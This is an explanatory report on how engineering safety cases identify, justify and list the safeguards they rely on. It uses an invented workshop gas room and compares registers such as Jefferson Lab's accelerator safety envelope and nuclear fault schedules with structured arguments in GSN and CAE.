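# The safeguards a safety case relies on: how they are identified, justified and listed

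## Safety cases and the safeguards behind them

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The use and setting are part of the claim, so a case for flying a helicopter over land in daylight does not cover flying it over the sea at night. Organisations that run nuclear plants, railways and military equipment write safety cases and revise them as the equipment ages or its use changes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case".

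Every safety case relies on safeguards, which are any equipment, design features, procedures or human actions that prevent or limit harm. Engineers usually call them "controls" and AI developers usually call them "mitigations", and both words mean safeguards in this report.

The organisation responsible for the hazard is also responsible for the safety case. *Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), places ownership with the "dutyholder", the body with the legal duty to keep a site safe. ONR also expects the people who will use the safety case, including operators and maintainers, to help prepare it. In defence work, a contractor often drafts the safety case, but a named official in the UK Ministry of Defence's project team still owns it. A safety committee then reviews the summary report, as does an independent safety auditor if the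 project has one. Some systems also need a regulator's approval. The ministry wants people to keep trying to refute the evidence and arguments throughout the life of the system. It also accepts that an honest safety case may conclude that the system is not safe enough.

With a checklist of prescribed requirements, a regulator or standards body decides in advance what, say, a gas store needs (an alarm, a yearly test, a sign on the door), and an inspector confirms that each item is there. The people who wrote the checklist did the reasoning, perhaps years earlier and about gas stores in general, whereas a safety case requires the operator to do the reasoning for this particular store and show it to someone who may disagree. ONR prescribes no format and tells its inspectors not to insist on one, but to judge whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety. The guide quotes Lord Cullen,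 from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, as saying that the purpose of such regimes is to "encourage people to think as actively as they can to reduce risks."

An inspector can work through a checklist quickly, and a good one records the lessons of past accidents. But checklists can make the people who follow them complacent. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), a study of a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, warned that some companies limit their safety efforts once they feel that following the standards fulfils their duties. Safety cases can also become a compliance exercise. ONR's guide reprints findings from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died. He described safety cases drawn up only for compliance, in a mechanical format, some of them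 by secretaries at consultancy firms. Where the law sets an absolute requirement, a safety case must show that the system meets it, as well as showing that the risks have been reduced.

The reasoning in a safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement that the authors set out to show is true. ONR's example is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of radioactive material, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument explains how the evidence supports the claim, and it should state its assumptions. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, and many of the lowest-level claims depend on a safeguard working as expected.

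### A room with a gas cylinder

A safety case can rely in different ways on the things that keep people safe. In an invented example, a workshop keeps a cylinder of odourless toxic gas in a closed room where two technicians work, with an office on the other side of one wall. The owner writes a safety case with the top-level claim that a gas leak will not seriously injure anyone in the building. Four things are relevant to this claim: a leak alarm, an extraction fan, the thick concrete wall on the office side, and a rule against keeping more than one cylinder in the room.

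The argument for the technicians is that they can leave in time. If the valve breaks while the fan is off, gas reaches a dangerous level in four minutes. The alarm sounds within 30 seconds and the technicians need another minute to get out, so they have two and a half minutes to spare. The evidence is a calculation of how fast the gas builds up, test records for the alarm and a timed evacuation drill. The argument for the office staff is that the gas stays in the room, so they do not breathe it.

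| Feature | What the authors wrote about it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leak alarm | It gets the technicians out in time | Credited safeguard |
| Extraction fan | It is a useful extra; the calculation assumes it is off | Uncredited safeguard |
| One-cylinder rule | It fixes the quantity of gas used in the calculation | Initial condition |
| Concrete wall | Nothing; the calculation keeps the gas in one room | Unlisted safeguard |

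To find the status of each feature, take it away and see what happens to the conclusion.

The gas has no smell, so without the alarm the technicians have no warning until they feel ill. The argument about time then fails, and so does the claim it supports. The authors therefore named the alarm as something they were relying on, which makes it a credited safeguard. *Hazard Control Selection and Management Requirements* (2024), from the particle accelerator laboratory SLAC, reserves the term "credited control" for one that a hazard analysis has formally designated as essential protection against unacceptable risk. PPPL's *Accelerator Safety @ NSTX-U* (2025), a briefing on a fusion experiment at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, gives a plainer test, which is that a credited control moves a risk from the unacceptable range into the acceptable one. Its examples include alarms that warn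 of low oxygen where very cold liquefied gas might escape.

The fan is an uncredited safeguard, meaning that the conclusion does not depend on it. The authors calculated the margin with the fan off, so it is still two and a half minutes without the fan. The room is somewhat more dangerous, though, because a working fan would have slowed the build-up of gas.

Without the one-cylinder rule, the alarm can work correctly and still not give the technicians enough time to leave. Suppose someone keeps six cylinders in a rack, the rack falls, and all six valves break. Gas builds up six times as fast and reaches the dangerous level in 40 seconds, but the technicians need 90 seconds to hear the alarm and get out. The rule limited the size of the accident analysed in the safety case, so the calculation no longer applies without it.

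A fact of this kind is called an initial condition when analysts take it as given at the start of the analysis. The US Department of Energy's standard for nonreactor nuclear facilities (DOE, 2014) gives examples such as limits on the inventory of hazardous material, the layout of a building, and material kept only inside a certified shipping container. DOE requires analysts to document such conditions and to work out whether controls are needed to keep them true. If the facility later drops the protection, the analysts may no longer use the assumption. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests putting assumptions in a separate report, so that people with direct knowledge of the subject can check them well before they receive the finished safety case report.

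An electrician then cuts an opening in the wall for some cables. At the next leak, gas flows through it into the office, where there is no alarm, and the claim fails just as it did when the alarm was missing. This time, though, the electrician could have read the whole safety case beforehand and found no reason not to cut. The wall is an unlisted safeguard because the conclusion depends on it but the safety case doesn't identify it as credited. One more sentence identifying it as credited would have made it a listed safeguard.

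A safety case can mention a safeguard without listing it as one. Suppose that the installer had put the alarm's sensor inside the extraction duct, where gas reaches it only while the fan is drawing air. The alarm would then not detect gas with the fan off. The safety case calls the fan an extra, which would be wrong here because the technicians' escape would depend on it. Under SLAC's rules and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Policy for Selection of Safety Related Credited Controls* (2021), whoever selects a credited control must trace the other systems it needs to work, and the relevant part of each becomes part of the credited control.

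The fan in its original role is an example of defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that people stay safe when one fails. The layers have to be independent. If an alarm and a fan share an electrical circuit, one blown fuse disables both. SLAC generally requires several independent credited control systems against its highest risks. For medium risks it wants at least one, supported by uncredited safeguards. SLAC calls an uncredited safeguard a "defense-in-depth control", although credited safeguards also provide defence in depth.

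### What the status changes in practice

A safeguard's status determines how people treat it day to day. At SLAC, each credited control system has a named owner. People outside the line organisation responsible for the system must review it before it enters service, and staff test it then and at set intervals afterwards. Nobody may change it without a thorough review and the owner's approval. Where practical, designers must also make it fail safe, so that a power cut or a broken part leaves the protection in place. In the workshop, a technician would be responsible for the alarm, staff would test it on a schedule, and nobody could move the sensor without a signature.

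All of this takes time and money, so laboratories try to keep the credited set small. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tells its designers to credit only the essential controls, a "limited subset" of those in the facility, so that staff can give them close attention. Crediting the fan and the sign on the door along with the alarm would leave less maintenance effort for each.

Uncredited safeguards get lighter treatment. SLAC requires staff to check periodically that they still work, and to make sure that any change keeps the required level of safety. DOE (2026), answering questions about its standard, confirms that controls below its top two classes also go through change review when a proposed change involves them, because they contribute to defence in depth. An unlisted safeguard may not be checked at all, and may stay in place only until someone has a reason to remove it.

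The Therac-25 overdoses, which Leveson and Turner studied, show how people can remove a safeguard without knowing what it prevents. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine whose predecessor, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that investigators later linked to deaths in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks, which block a dangerous setting whatever the software does, kept the error from doing the same harm. Leveson recounts in *Safeware* that the manufacturer trusted the computer on the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of the existing interlocks. The people who made that decision did not know about the error, and the quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the new machine reused some of the Therac-20's software. Leveson and Turner also found that the first safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software, although safety now depended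 almost entirely on it. They propose, among other remedies, recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody inadvertently undoes one in a later modification.

Classifying a safeguard as critical does little good if people don't act on the classification. A release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas, led to the deaths of four workers at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. DuPont had classified the building's ventilation fans as critical process safety equipment, according to *DuPont La Porte Interim Recommendations* (2015), which the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) issued during its investigation. Neither fan was running. CSB's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant* records that someone had written an "urgent" work order nearly a month earlier. Investigators also found the building's toxic gas detection inadequate. The Board's preliminary calculations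 showed that the air inside would probably still have become lethal with both fans running.

Engineers and safety researchers disagree about how to record safeguards. Some favour a binding list, such as the nuclear industry's official registers and fault schedules, so that anyone planning a change can look up what they must not disturb. Others favour a structured argument, often drawn in a special notation, and say that a list leaves out the reasons reviewers need to judge whether the safeguards are enough. Sceptics have little confidence in either, because writers can overlook the same things in a list as in an argument, and a finished document can make everyone feel safer than they are.

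## The case for listing every safeguard the safety case relies on

The electrician who cut through the workshop wall needed only one line saying that the wall keeps gas out of the office and naming someone to ask, in a place where electricians look before they cut. People who favour a binding list argue from cases like this one. Most people who can disable a safeguard will never read the argument behind it, because they are busy replacing a pipe or running a night shift, and they would struggle to find out whether a wall matters from a document of several hundred pages.

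Making a list also requires the people who write the safety case to decide which safeguards they are relying on. If they list the alarm but not the fan, a colleague can quickly challenge that decision. An inspector can check the list against what is on the site. All of this works only if someone has the power to enforce the list, as someone does at the US government's particle accelerators.

### A register that binds the operator

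The US Department of Energy issued its first accelerator safety order in 1992, after people in the field saw a need for a standard suited to these machines, according to its *Accelerator Facility Safety Implementation Guide* (2014). The department's current order, 420.2E, *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), replaced a 2022 version in August 2026. It covers the contractors that run the department's larger accelerators but exempts small devices such as electron microscopes.

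The order defines credited controls as those "determined through a Safety Analysis to be essential for safe operation", where the operation is directly related to protecting workers, the public or the environment. A contractor must therefore use the analysis to decide which safeguards to credit, and cannot include one out of habit or leave one out because it is a nuisance to maintain.

That analysis goes into a Safety Assessment Document. The contractor first separates ordinary workplace hazards, which other safety programmes already cover, from those that come with the accelerator, such as radiation from the beam. An ordinary hazard stays in the analysis only if it could start or worsen an accelerator accident. For the accelerator's own hazards, the contractor describes the risk both with and without controls. The document must describe the credited safeguards in detail, and any additional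 ones as appropriate.

A much shorter document, the Accelerator Safety Envelope, then lists the credited safeguards along with operating limits and other requirements. Everything in the envelope has to be verifiable. For example, anyone can check a vent of a stated size with a tape measure, but "adequate ventilation" would be hard to verify.

The department's field manager must approve the envelope, which lists the safeguards, and every change to it. If an accident could still expose someone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation (ten times the yearly limit for a member of the public) with the controls working, a more senior official makes the decision. The contractor itself approves revisions to the Safety Assessment Document, which contains the reasoning behind the list, and only has to notify the department.

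If an activity violates the envelope, the contractor must stop it immediately and leave the equipment in a safe and stable state. The same applies when someone discovers an unintended violation, such as a shielding block that a crew moved and never put back. If the department ordered the shutdown, the field manager must approve the restart. Most managers would want to avoid losing weeks of beam time over a missing block, so the rule gives them a practical reason to know what is on the list.

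Contractors also have to screen changes before they make them, through what the department calls the Unreviewed Safety Issue process. Reviewers check whether a proposed activity would introduce an accelerator hazard that the approved envelope does not adequately address, or exceed one of the envelope's limits. If it would do either, the department must approve the activity before it begins. A list makes this review far easier, because reviewers can compare the proposal with each item instead of searching a long argument for sentences that the change might make false.

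SLAC took the idea of a credited control from the accelerator orders and also applies it to other hazards of similar risk. Each of the laboratory's directorates keeps an inventory of its credited systems. When several safeguards could do the same job, SLAC tells staff to prefer a passive device to one that has to act, and prevention to limiting the damage. Staff should also favour a safeguard that protects against several accidents, which helps to keep the inventory short.

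### One entry in Jefferson Lab's envelope

The Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in Virginia, or Jefferson Lab, uses electron beams to study atomic nuclei. Its draft *CEBAF-LERF Accelerator Safety Envelope* (2025) covers two of its accelerators. The lab wrote the draft under the previous version of the order, when the envelope had the same role, and describes the envelope as contractually binding. The requirements take up about a dozen pages, and the analysis behind them, the lab's *Safety Assessment Document* (2025), runs to more than 140.

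The draft has seventeen entries. Five cover passive features such as concrete shielding, three cover active systems such as interlocks and oxygen alarms, and nine cover administrative safeguards, most of which set minimum staffing. For instance, the lab can send the beam to the experimental halls only if it has a security guard on its campus, a crew chief on the accelerator site and an operator, and either the chief or the operator must be in the control room.

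One of the shorter entries concerns nitrogen, which the lab pipes into its accelerator tunnels to purge vacuum equipment. Nitrogen isn't poisonous, but it displaces oxygen, and a leak may be invisible. In the lab's accident scenarios, workers become disoriented from lack of oxygen. The safeguard is an orifice, a plate with a small hole that limits how fast gas can flow through the supply pipe. The entry has four fields.

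Under the "Applicability" field, the orifice must be in place only when the pipe is charged with gas, people are in the affected area, and the lab's oxygen analysis for that area calls for an orifice. A maintenance crew can tell from this when it may remove the plate. Without this field, the crew would have to treat every removal as a violation or make up its own exceptions.

Under "Controls", Jefferson Lab states that the orifice holds the flow to a level that the tunnel's passive ventilation can disperse without a significant fall in oxygen. The entry gives no figure for the flow. According to the lab's Safety Assessment Document, plates with eighth-inch holes keep the flow in the main tunnel to five cubic feet a minute. At that rate, even with no fresh air, oxygen would take 12 days to fall to 19.5%, the level at which the lab's precautions begin. A technician who fitted a quarter-inch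 plate, with four times the open area, could not tell from the entry's description of the control that it was the wrong part.

The checks in the "Management and Surveillance" field might reveal the mistake. The orifice plate must be in place and labelled. At least every two years, staff must test that it works and meets the requirements of the oxygen analysis. They record the result in the system the lab uses to authorise operations. For an accelerator section in active use, missing a surveillance deadline is a violation even if the plate turns out to be perfect.

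The last field, "Acceptable Compensatory Measures", applies while the orifice is out of action. Work may continue if the written procedures for the area include the protections in the lab's oxygen-deficiency programme. Any other substitute needs an evaluation by an internal safety board and approval from the Department of Energy's site office. Agreeing on the substitute in advance means that staff don't have to devise one under time pressure when the orifice breaks.

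The nitrogen lines also have valves that close automatically if the power fails. Jefferson Lab classes these as defence in depth, so it does not list them in the envelope. The lab still controls changes to them, but at a lower level than changes to the orifices.

The entry for permanent shielding most closely resembles the workshop wall. Part of the radiation shielding is earth heaped over the tunnels, which looks like any other earth to someone with a digger. The envelope lists it, and excavating there requires a permit. The lab inspects the earth before operation and the concrete at least every five years. The lab also lists the concrete enclosure, even though its analysts assume from the start that it is in place.

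The lab also removes safeguards from the register, and its revision history gives a short reason each time. In 2018 it removed a permanent magnet because Hall D, one of its experimental halls, and the hall's "tagger" area share the same states in the personnel safety system, the interlocks that keep people and beam apart. Presumably nobody can be in one area while the beam runs in the other, so the magnet isn't needed. The same revision removed wording about radiation surveys before entry, because the lab's analysis had counted the surveys only as defence in depth. In 2022 the lab removed a vent that it had credited on one of its beam lines. The history records that the vent was no longer required and gives the number of a 2021 safety review, which readers have to find to learn why.

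In the magnet's case another safeguard seems to have taken over, and with the surveys the lab was bringing the register into line with its own analysis, so on this record it wasn't simply accepting more risk. The lab also made changes in the other direction. In January 2022 it gave credited status to shielding that already stood around the injector, where the beam begins. The advantage of the register is that each of these decisions left a dated record and, in the envelope, needed the government's approval, whereas nobody at the workshop had to approve the hole in the wall.

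### Fault schedules

A register sorts the safeguards by type, which makes it easy to look up a magnet or a vent. It is less useful for finding out what protects people in a particular accident, because the same safeguard can have a different status in different accidents. Jefferson Lab, for example, credits its tunnels' ceiling vents against one kind of gas leak and counts them only as defence in depth against another.

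Nuclear sites in Britain list safeguards by the accident they protect against, in a table called a fault schedule. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, describes the schedule as long-established good practice. Two of the regulator's principles set out its purpose. Under one of them, FA.8, a licensee should link each fault to its possible course and to the safeguards against it, clearly enough for someone else to audit. The analysis should cover all the faults the plant must be designed to withstand, identify what the safeguards must achieve, and demonstrate that they are suitable and sufficient. The schedule summarises that demonstration.

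The other principle, ESS.11, lists what belongs in each row. The licensee gives the fault that starts the accident, how often to expect it, and what it could do. The licensee then lists the safety systems and procedures that protect against the fault, along with any passive features it claims. The row ends with how often the accident would still happen despite the safeguards, and the overall claim about protection.

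Each row also has a place for "beneficial safety-related systems", meaning equipment that is there to run the plant but happens to help with safety. Analysts are not allowed to count on that help when they test whether the claimed safeguards are good enough, so this equipment is uncredited. The row shows credited and uncredited safeguards side by side while keeping them distinct.

The gas room needs at least two rows. The frequencies below are invented, and the first row assumes that the alarm fails in one of every hundred leaks.

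| Fault and frequency | State of the room | What could happen | Safeguards claimed | Helpful, but not claimed | Overall claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder valve breaks while technicians are at work; once in 50 years | One cylinder, fan off | Gas reaches a dangerous level in four minutes and poisons the technicians | Leak alarm; technicians leave when it sounds | Extraction fan | Technicians get out with two and a half minutes to spare; harm about once in 5,000 years |
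| Gas hose splits in the evening, with the technicians gone and the office still busy; once in 20 years | One cylinder, fan off | Gas spreads to the office and poisons the staff there | Concrete wall with no openings | Extraction fan; alarm, if someone in the office hears it | Gas stays in the room; no frequency yet, because nobody has inspected the wall |

The second row is the best argument for this kind of list. In the original safety case, it was possible to claim that the gas stays in the room without naming what keeps it there, but whoever fills in the schedule has to name it. The alarm sounds in an empty room and the fan is off, so it must be the wall. Once the wall is listed, the next question is how anyone knows that it has no holes.

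This works only if somebody thinks of the fault. An analyst who forgot about the office would never write the second row, and the finished table would look just as complete without it. The analyst must also imagine the accident without the wall, which is hard when the wall has been there for forty years.

A fault schedule doesn't help the electrician much either, because he would have to guess which accident the wall is listed under. Some licensees therefore add an engineering schedule, which is organised by plant system instead of by fault. The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes it as a summary of what each system must do, linked to the source of the requirement, and it can include design codes, maintenance and inspection. In the workshop, the entry for the wall would record that it keeps gas out of the office, that the second fault depends on it, that it must have no unsealed openings,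 and that someone inspects it every year and after any building work. The entry for the alarm would include the position of the sensor. A licensee can also draw up a hazard schedule, which shows what fire or flood could do in each compartment of the building.

The regulator lets the licensee decide the layout of all these tables and the format of the safety case itself, because sites differ too much for a single form. A reactor's schedule may need a column for operating modes that would be irrelevant to a waste store, and one site may need several schedules. A licensee can add whatever its users need, such as how many pumps must work and how many are available, whether a safeguard starts automatically, and which power or cooling supplies it depends on, as long as the table stays legible on a landscape page. Because layouts vary, inspectors can't compare two sites' schedules line by line.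 They have to look across the schedules and the underlying analysis and form their own view.

A new edition of the principles may change the rows of the fault schedule. The consultation draft of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) brings the text on fault schedules from FA.8 and ESS.11 into a single principle, DBA.5. It also adds that the analysis should demonstrate a sufficient balance across the levels of defence in depth. That would be hard to demonstrate for the gas room, because one wall is the only safeguard anyone is willing to claim for the office staff. Elsewhere in the draft, the regulator expects the schedule to include human actions that the safety case relies on, such as the technicians' exit.

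The draft also drops the separate mention of beneficial safety-related systems. Each row now covers "safety measures", which the draft defines broadly as anything that delivers or contributes to a safety function. The fan contributes, so a licensee could reasonably enter it in the same cell as the alarm. Another principle still contains the rule against assuming that safety-related equipment will help, so the analysis should come out the same. But a reader of the table might no longer be able to tell whether the technicians' lives depend on the fan or the alarm. Licensees would do well to keep the old column, which they are free to do.

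### Offshore oil and gas

Offshore operators in Britain also have to keep a list, and someone independent has to check it. The safety case regime there grew out of Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, in which explosions and fire on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. Under regulations from 2015, an operator must record the installation's safety and environmental critical elements, which most people in the industry still call safety-critical elements. These are the parts of the installation, including computer programs, whose purpose is to prevent or limit a major accident, or whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to one.

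The second half of that definition covers more than most lists of safeguards do. Few people would call a pipe that brings high-pressure gas up to the platform a safeguard, because its purpose is to move gas. But the definition includes it, because the pipe may destroy the platform if it bursts. By the same reasoning, the workshop would have to list the cylinder's valve.

The operator must invite an independent and competent person to comment on the record, and must note any reservations that person has. Independent people then examine the elements under a written scheme, to verify that they are suitable and stay in good condition. These people may not check work they have been responsible for if that could compromise their objectivity. The reservations are useful for catching omissions, because the verifier can object that something is missing before an accident happens.

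In Australian waters, an operator's safety case has to identify the control measures necessary to bring the risk of a major accident as low as reasonably practicable. It must also specify performance standards, which set out what a system, a piece of equipment, a person or a procedure has to achieve. Without a performance standard, an inspector can learn very little from the name of a safeguard. A leak alarm that sounds five minutes after the valve breaks is too late for the technicians, who have four minutes. If the performance standard requires the alarm to sound within 30 seconds, the inspector can fail one that takes five minutes.

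### What a list leaves open

Even with a written list, people have to decide when someone has violated it. Jefferson Lab considers most violations of its envelope very clear, but warns that telling a violation from a less severe safety concern "can be subjective", so its draft gives examples. The personnel safety system has two independent channels, and if both fail while the beam is on, the lab has violated its envelope. If only one fails, the other still protects people, and the lab does not count the safety function as lost. Running the beam with too few qualified operators or leaving a gate unlocked when the envelope requires a lock is also a violation.

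The examples don't cover every case, and the lab doesn't claim that they do. Suppose a movable shielding block sits a few centimetres out of position. The lab's safety board would have to decide whether the shielding is "in place", and the answer might depend on how much radiation gets past it. The laboratory's director sets up this board, and finding a violation stops the beam, so the members have some reason to prefer the milder classification. An observer from the Department of Energy's site office sits with them, which should help counter that incentive.

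This weakness is real but small. Without a list, people would not have agreed that the block mattered, so they would never have argued about a few centimetres. The list narrows the dispute to whether a particular safeguard does what its entry requires, and well-written entries narrow it further.

A more serious objection is that even a complete list doesn't show that the safeguards on it are enough. Someone who reads that a workshop relies on a leak alarm can check that the alarm exists, but needs the four minutes, the 30 seconds and the timed drill to tell whether one alarm will save two technicians.

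Supporters of lists can fairly reply that nobody proposes discarding the reasoning. They intend the analysis for reviewers and the list for everyone else. The Department of Energy requires a Safety Assessment Document to support every envelope, and Britain's nuclear regulator treats the fault schedule as a summary that cannot hold the whole analysis.

The arrangement depends on the two documents agreeing, and they can disagree. The table from which Jefferson Lab built the envelope links the nitrogen orifices to two accident scenarios, but the lab's table of accidents credits them in only one, a leak in which gas mixes through the tunnel without a visible plume. For the other, a sudden, uncontrolled leak of nitrogen or helium, the table of accidents instead credits the oxygen monitoring system, the ceiling vents, and the doors and overhead barriers that slow the gas on its way to the stairwells.

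This is probably a clerical slip, and the lab must test the orifices either way because they are on the register. A list does make such a slip easier to find, since anyone can compare the numbered rows, while a similar omission in forty pages of prose might never be noticed. But the register doesn't show whether the remaining safeguards are enough against a sudden leak or the lab needs the orifices there as well. A reviewer who wants to know has to go back to the reasoning.

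## The case for a structured argument in place of a list

People who favour a structured argument would start with the reasoning for why people are safe and treat any list of safeguards as a by-product. In their view, a leak alarm matters only because it warns two technicians in time to walk out. If the owner moved the technicians to another building, even a working alarm would protect nobody. They would therefore make the claim that the technicians get out the main record, and put the alarm under it as one of the reasons to believe that claim.

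The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation, publishes the rules for drawing such arguments. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) lists common mistakes, including opening with the claim "Interlocks fitted to machinery" when the aim is to reduce the risk from a particular hazard. An author who starts from the interlocks never has to explain why they were the right way to reduce that risk.

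Aviation gives this view some support. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a system that failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to an earlier step, in which engineers check whether the requirements deal with every hazard. Their example is the fatal crashes of Boeing 737s with the MCAS flight-control software, whose designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. This record supports putting effort into the reasoning, though it doesn't show that drawing the reasoning as a diagram would have prevented the crashes.

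### The gas room as a tree

Researchers at the University of York created the Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, in the early 1990s. In a GSN diagram, each claim appears in a rectangle called a goal. Arrows lead down from a goal to the smaller goals that support it, and each branch ends in a circle called a solution, which refers to a piece of evidence. A parallelogram called a strategy can go between a goal and its supporting goals to describe the reasoning that connects them.

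Three kinds of note sit to the side. A context note defines a term or points to background material, such as a list of hazards. A justification gives the reason for a choice. An assumption is what SCSC calls an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The workshop owner might draw the gas room like this:

- Goal 1: A gas leak will not seriously injure anyone in the building.
  - Strategy: Argue separately for the technicians and the office staff.
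    - Goal 2: The technicians get out before the gas reaches a dangerous level.
      - Assumption: The room contains one cylinder.
      - Goal 3: With the fan off, the gas takes four minutes to reach a dangerous level. Solution: the build-up calculation.
      - Goal 4: The alarm sounds within 30 seconds. Solution: the test records.
      - Goal 5: The technicians get out within a minute of the alarm. Solution: the timed drill.
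    - Goal 6: The office staff do not breathe the gas.
      - Assumption: The gas stays in the room.
      - Solution: A floor plan showing that the office is a separate room.

A reviewer can quickly see why 30 seconds is fast enough for the alarm. They can also see the status of the alarm and the fan, because Goal 2 depends on Goal 4 and Goal 3 assumes that the fan is off.

The main alternative is Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE. Its claims and evidence correspond to GSN's goals and solutions. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the argument as a bridging rule that connects what the author already knows to the claim, and the author can add side claims to support the rule. The owner might record "the gas stays in the room" as a side claim, and a reader is more likely to ask for evidence of something called a claim. However,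 side claims can also be bare assumptions, so changing the notation does not guarantee that evidence will be given. Claim trees are another option, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats as a simplified form of GSN.

### Where a safeguard can hide

Every branch of the owner's tree ends in evidence, but the floor plan shows only that there are two rooms. The argument that the office staff are protected rests on an assumption, and the tree doesn't mention the wall that makes it true. GSN allows this, because an assumption needs no support and, once attached to a goal, applies to the whole branch below. The tree also presents the one-cylinder rule as a fact, although someone has to enforce it at every delivery.

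An assumption can be a legitimate way to leave a question to somebody else. Adelard, which makes software for drawing these diagrams, suggests using one where another party deals with the claim. If the landlord looks after the wall, the workshop owner can reasonably leave the proof to the landlord, provided the landlord knows about it.

Unsupported claims are harder to spot in context notes, because context notes don't look like claims. In one of SCSC's examples of bad practice, an author claims that a system fails less than once in a million years and adds, as context, that it has no common-mode failures, meaning that no single cause can disable several parts at once. The claimed failure rate may depend entirely on that being true. SCSC corrects the example by relabelling the note as an assumption, which is more honest but still doesn't require anyone to prove it. The owner could do better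 by writing "the wall keeps the gas out of the office" as a goal and marking it with a hollow diamond, GSN's symbol for a claim that the author has not yet argued for.

A strategy can also contain a hidden claim. If the owner had written "argue separately for the technicians and the office staff, the only people at risk", the last five words would need evidence, but the tree has no place for it. SCSC calls such strategies "load-bearing" and tells authors to avoid them.

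Even experienced readers may disagree about what a context note does. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon found that the notation's definitions allow several interpretations. Two people could approve the same diagram while disagreeing about whether the top claim depends on a particular note, and one of them would have more confidence in the system than the argument justifies.

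### Giving reasons for every link

One fix is to make safety case authors justify the links between the boxes in an argument diagram as well as the boxes. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, starts from the complaint that authors mix an argument for how the system prevents harm with an argument for why anyone should trust that explanation. The combined argument is large and often "rambling", and authors can leave out something necessary without noticing.

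They therefore limit the safety argument to things with a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. Everything about trust goes into a separate confidence argument, which the author connects to the safety argument at marked places called assurance claim points. In GSN, these are small black squares on the links.

Where a square marks the link between a goal and its supporting goals, the author has to give reasons to think that the supporting goals are enough. For a link to a context note or an assumption, the author has to show that the statement is appropriate and trustworthy. For a link to evidence, the author has to show that the evidence is good enough for the claim. In each case the author gives grounds for belief, identifies what remains unknown, and explains why the gaps are tolerable. A gap may be tolerable because contrary evidence probably doesn't exist, or because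 the rest of the argument would still hold if it did.

If there is a square beside the claim "the gas stays in the room", the owner has to write down a reason for believing it. The obvious reason is the concrete wall, which raises the question of whether anyone has checked the wall recently. The wall is now in the document, but in the confidence argument. A careful author would move it to the safety argument because it is part of the chain of causes.

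Authors don't always take that step, and it may be missing from the paper's own worked example, a hypothetical insulin pump. The safety argument relies on the pump's design document, which would be misleading if a patient had altered the pump. Hawkins and colleagues accept that possibility partly because the pump's internal checks would probably detect tampering and raise an alarm. Those checks are a safeguard, but the published part of the example mentions them only as a reason to trust the document, where a maintenance engineer would be unlikely to look for them.

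The method also takes a lot of work. Hawkins and colleagues concede that defending every link in a large safety case may be impractical, and suggest prioritising the most significant arguments for risk reduction. In the workshop, that could mean more work on the alarm, which already gets everyone's attention, and none on the wall. The SCSC has since added claim points to GSN. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) now argues that a better process for producing safety cases will help more than new notations and tools.

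### Starting from doubts

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim in an argument. The author must either answer it or accept it as a remaining doubt. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, built a method called eliminative argumentation around defeaters. In this method, an author gains confidence in a claim by finding its defeaters and removing them one by one.

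Doubts about a claim, called defeaters, come in three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a detector in the office having picked up gas during last month's leak. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the floor plan being older than the latest building work. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is right. For example, two separate rooms can still have a hole between them.

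The author takes a claim and adds a doubt beginning with "unless", as in "The gas stays in the room, unless there is an opening in the wall." The author then answers the doubt with further claims and evidence, such as a yearly inspection and a permit for drilling. If there is no good answer, the doubt stays in the diagram for managers and regulators to see.

The software company BlackBerry QNX describes the method as asking engineers to argue that their system is unsafe. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they set out to show, so the company's idea is that these engineers will look for evidence that the system is unsafe. This is plausible, but it is a user's account of its own practice, not a test.

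Someone still has to think of the ways a structured argument could fail. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, point out that engineers have no structured way to search for these defeaters. The paper sorts real examples into seven categories that could serve as prompts. The current version of GSN also lets a reviewer add a challenge to any part of a diagram and cross out whatever fails. This includes context notes, as well as assumptions that nobody has to defend.

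### Closing the gaps in the reasoning

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby set out a version of CAE with stricter logic. Its steps should be mostly deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion has to be true. Safety case authors may use an inductive step, which makes the conclusion likely but not certain, only where they have no alternative, and they must then justify the gap. They also record the defeaters they have dealt with.

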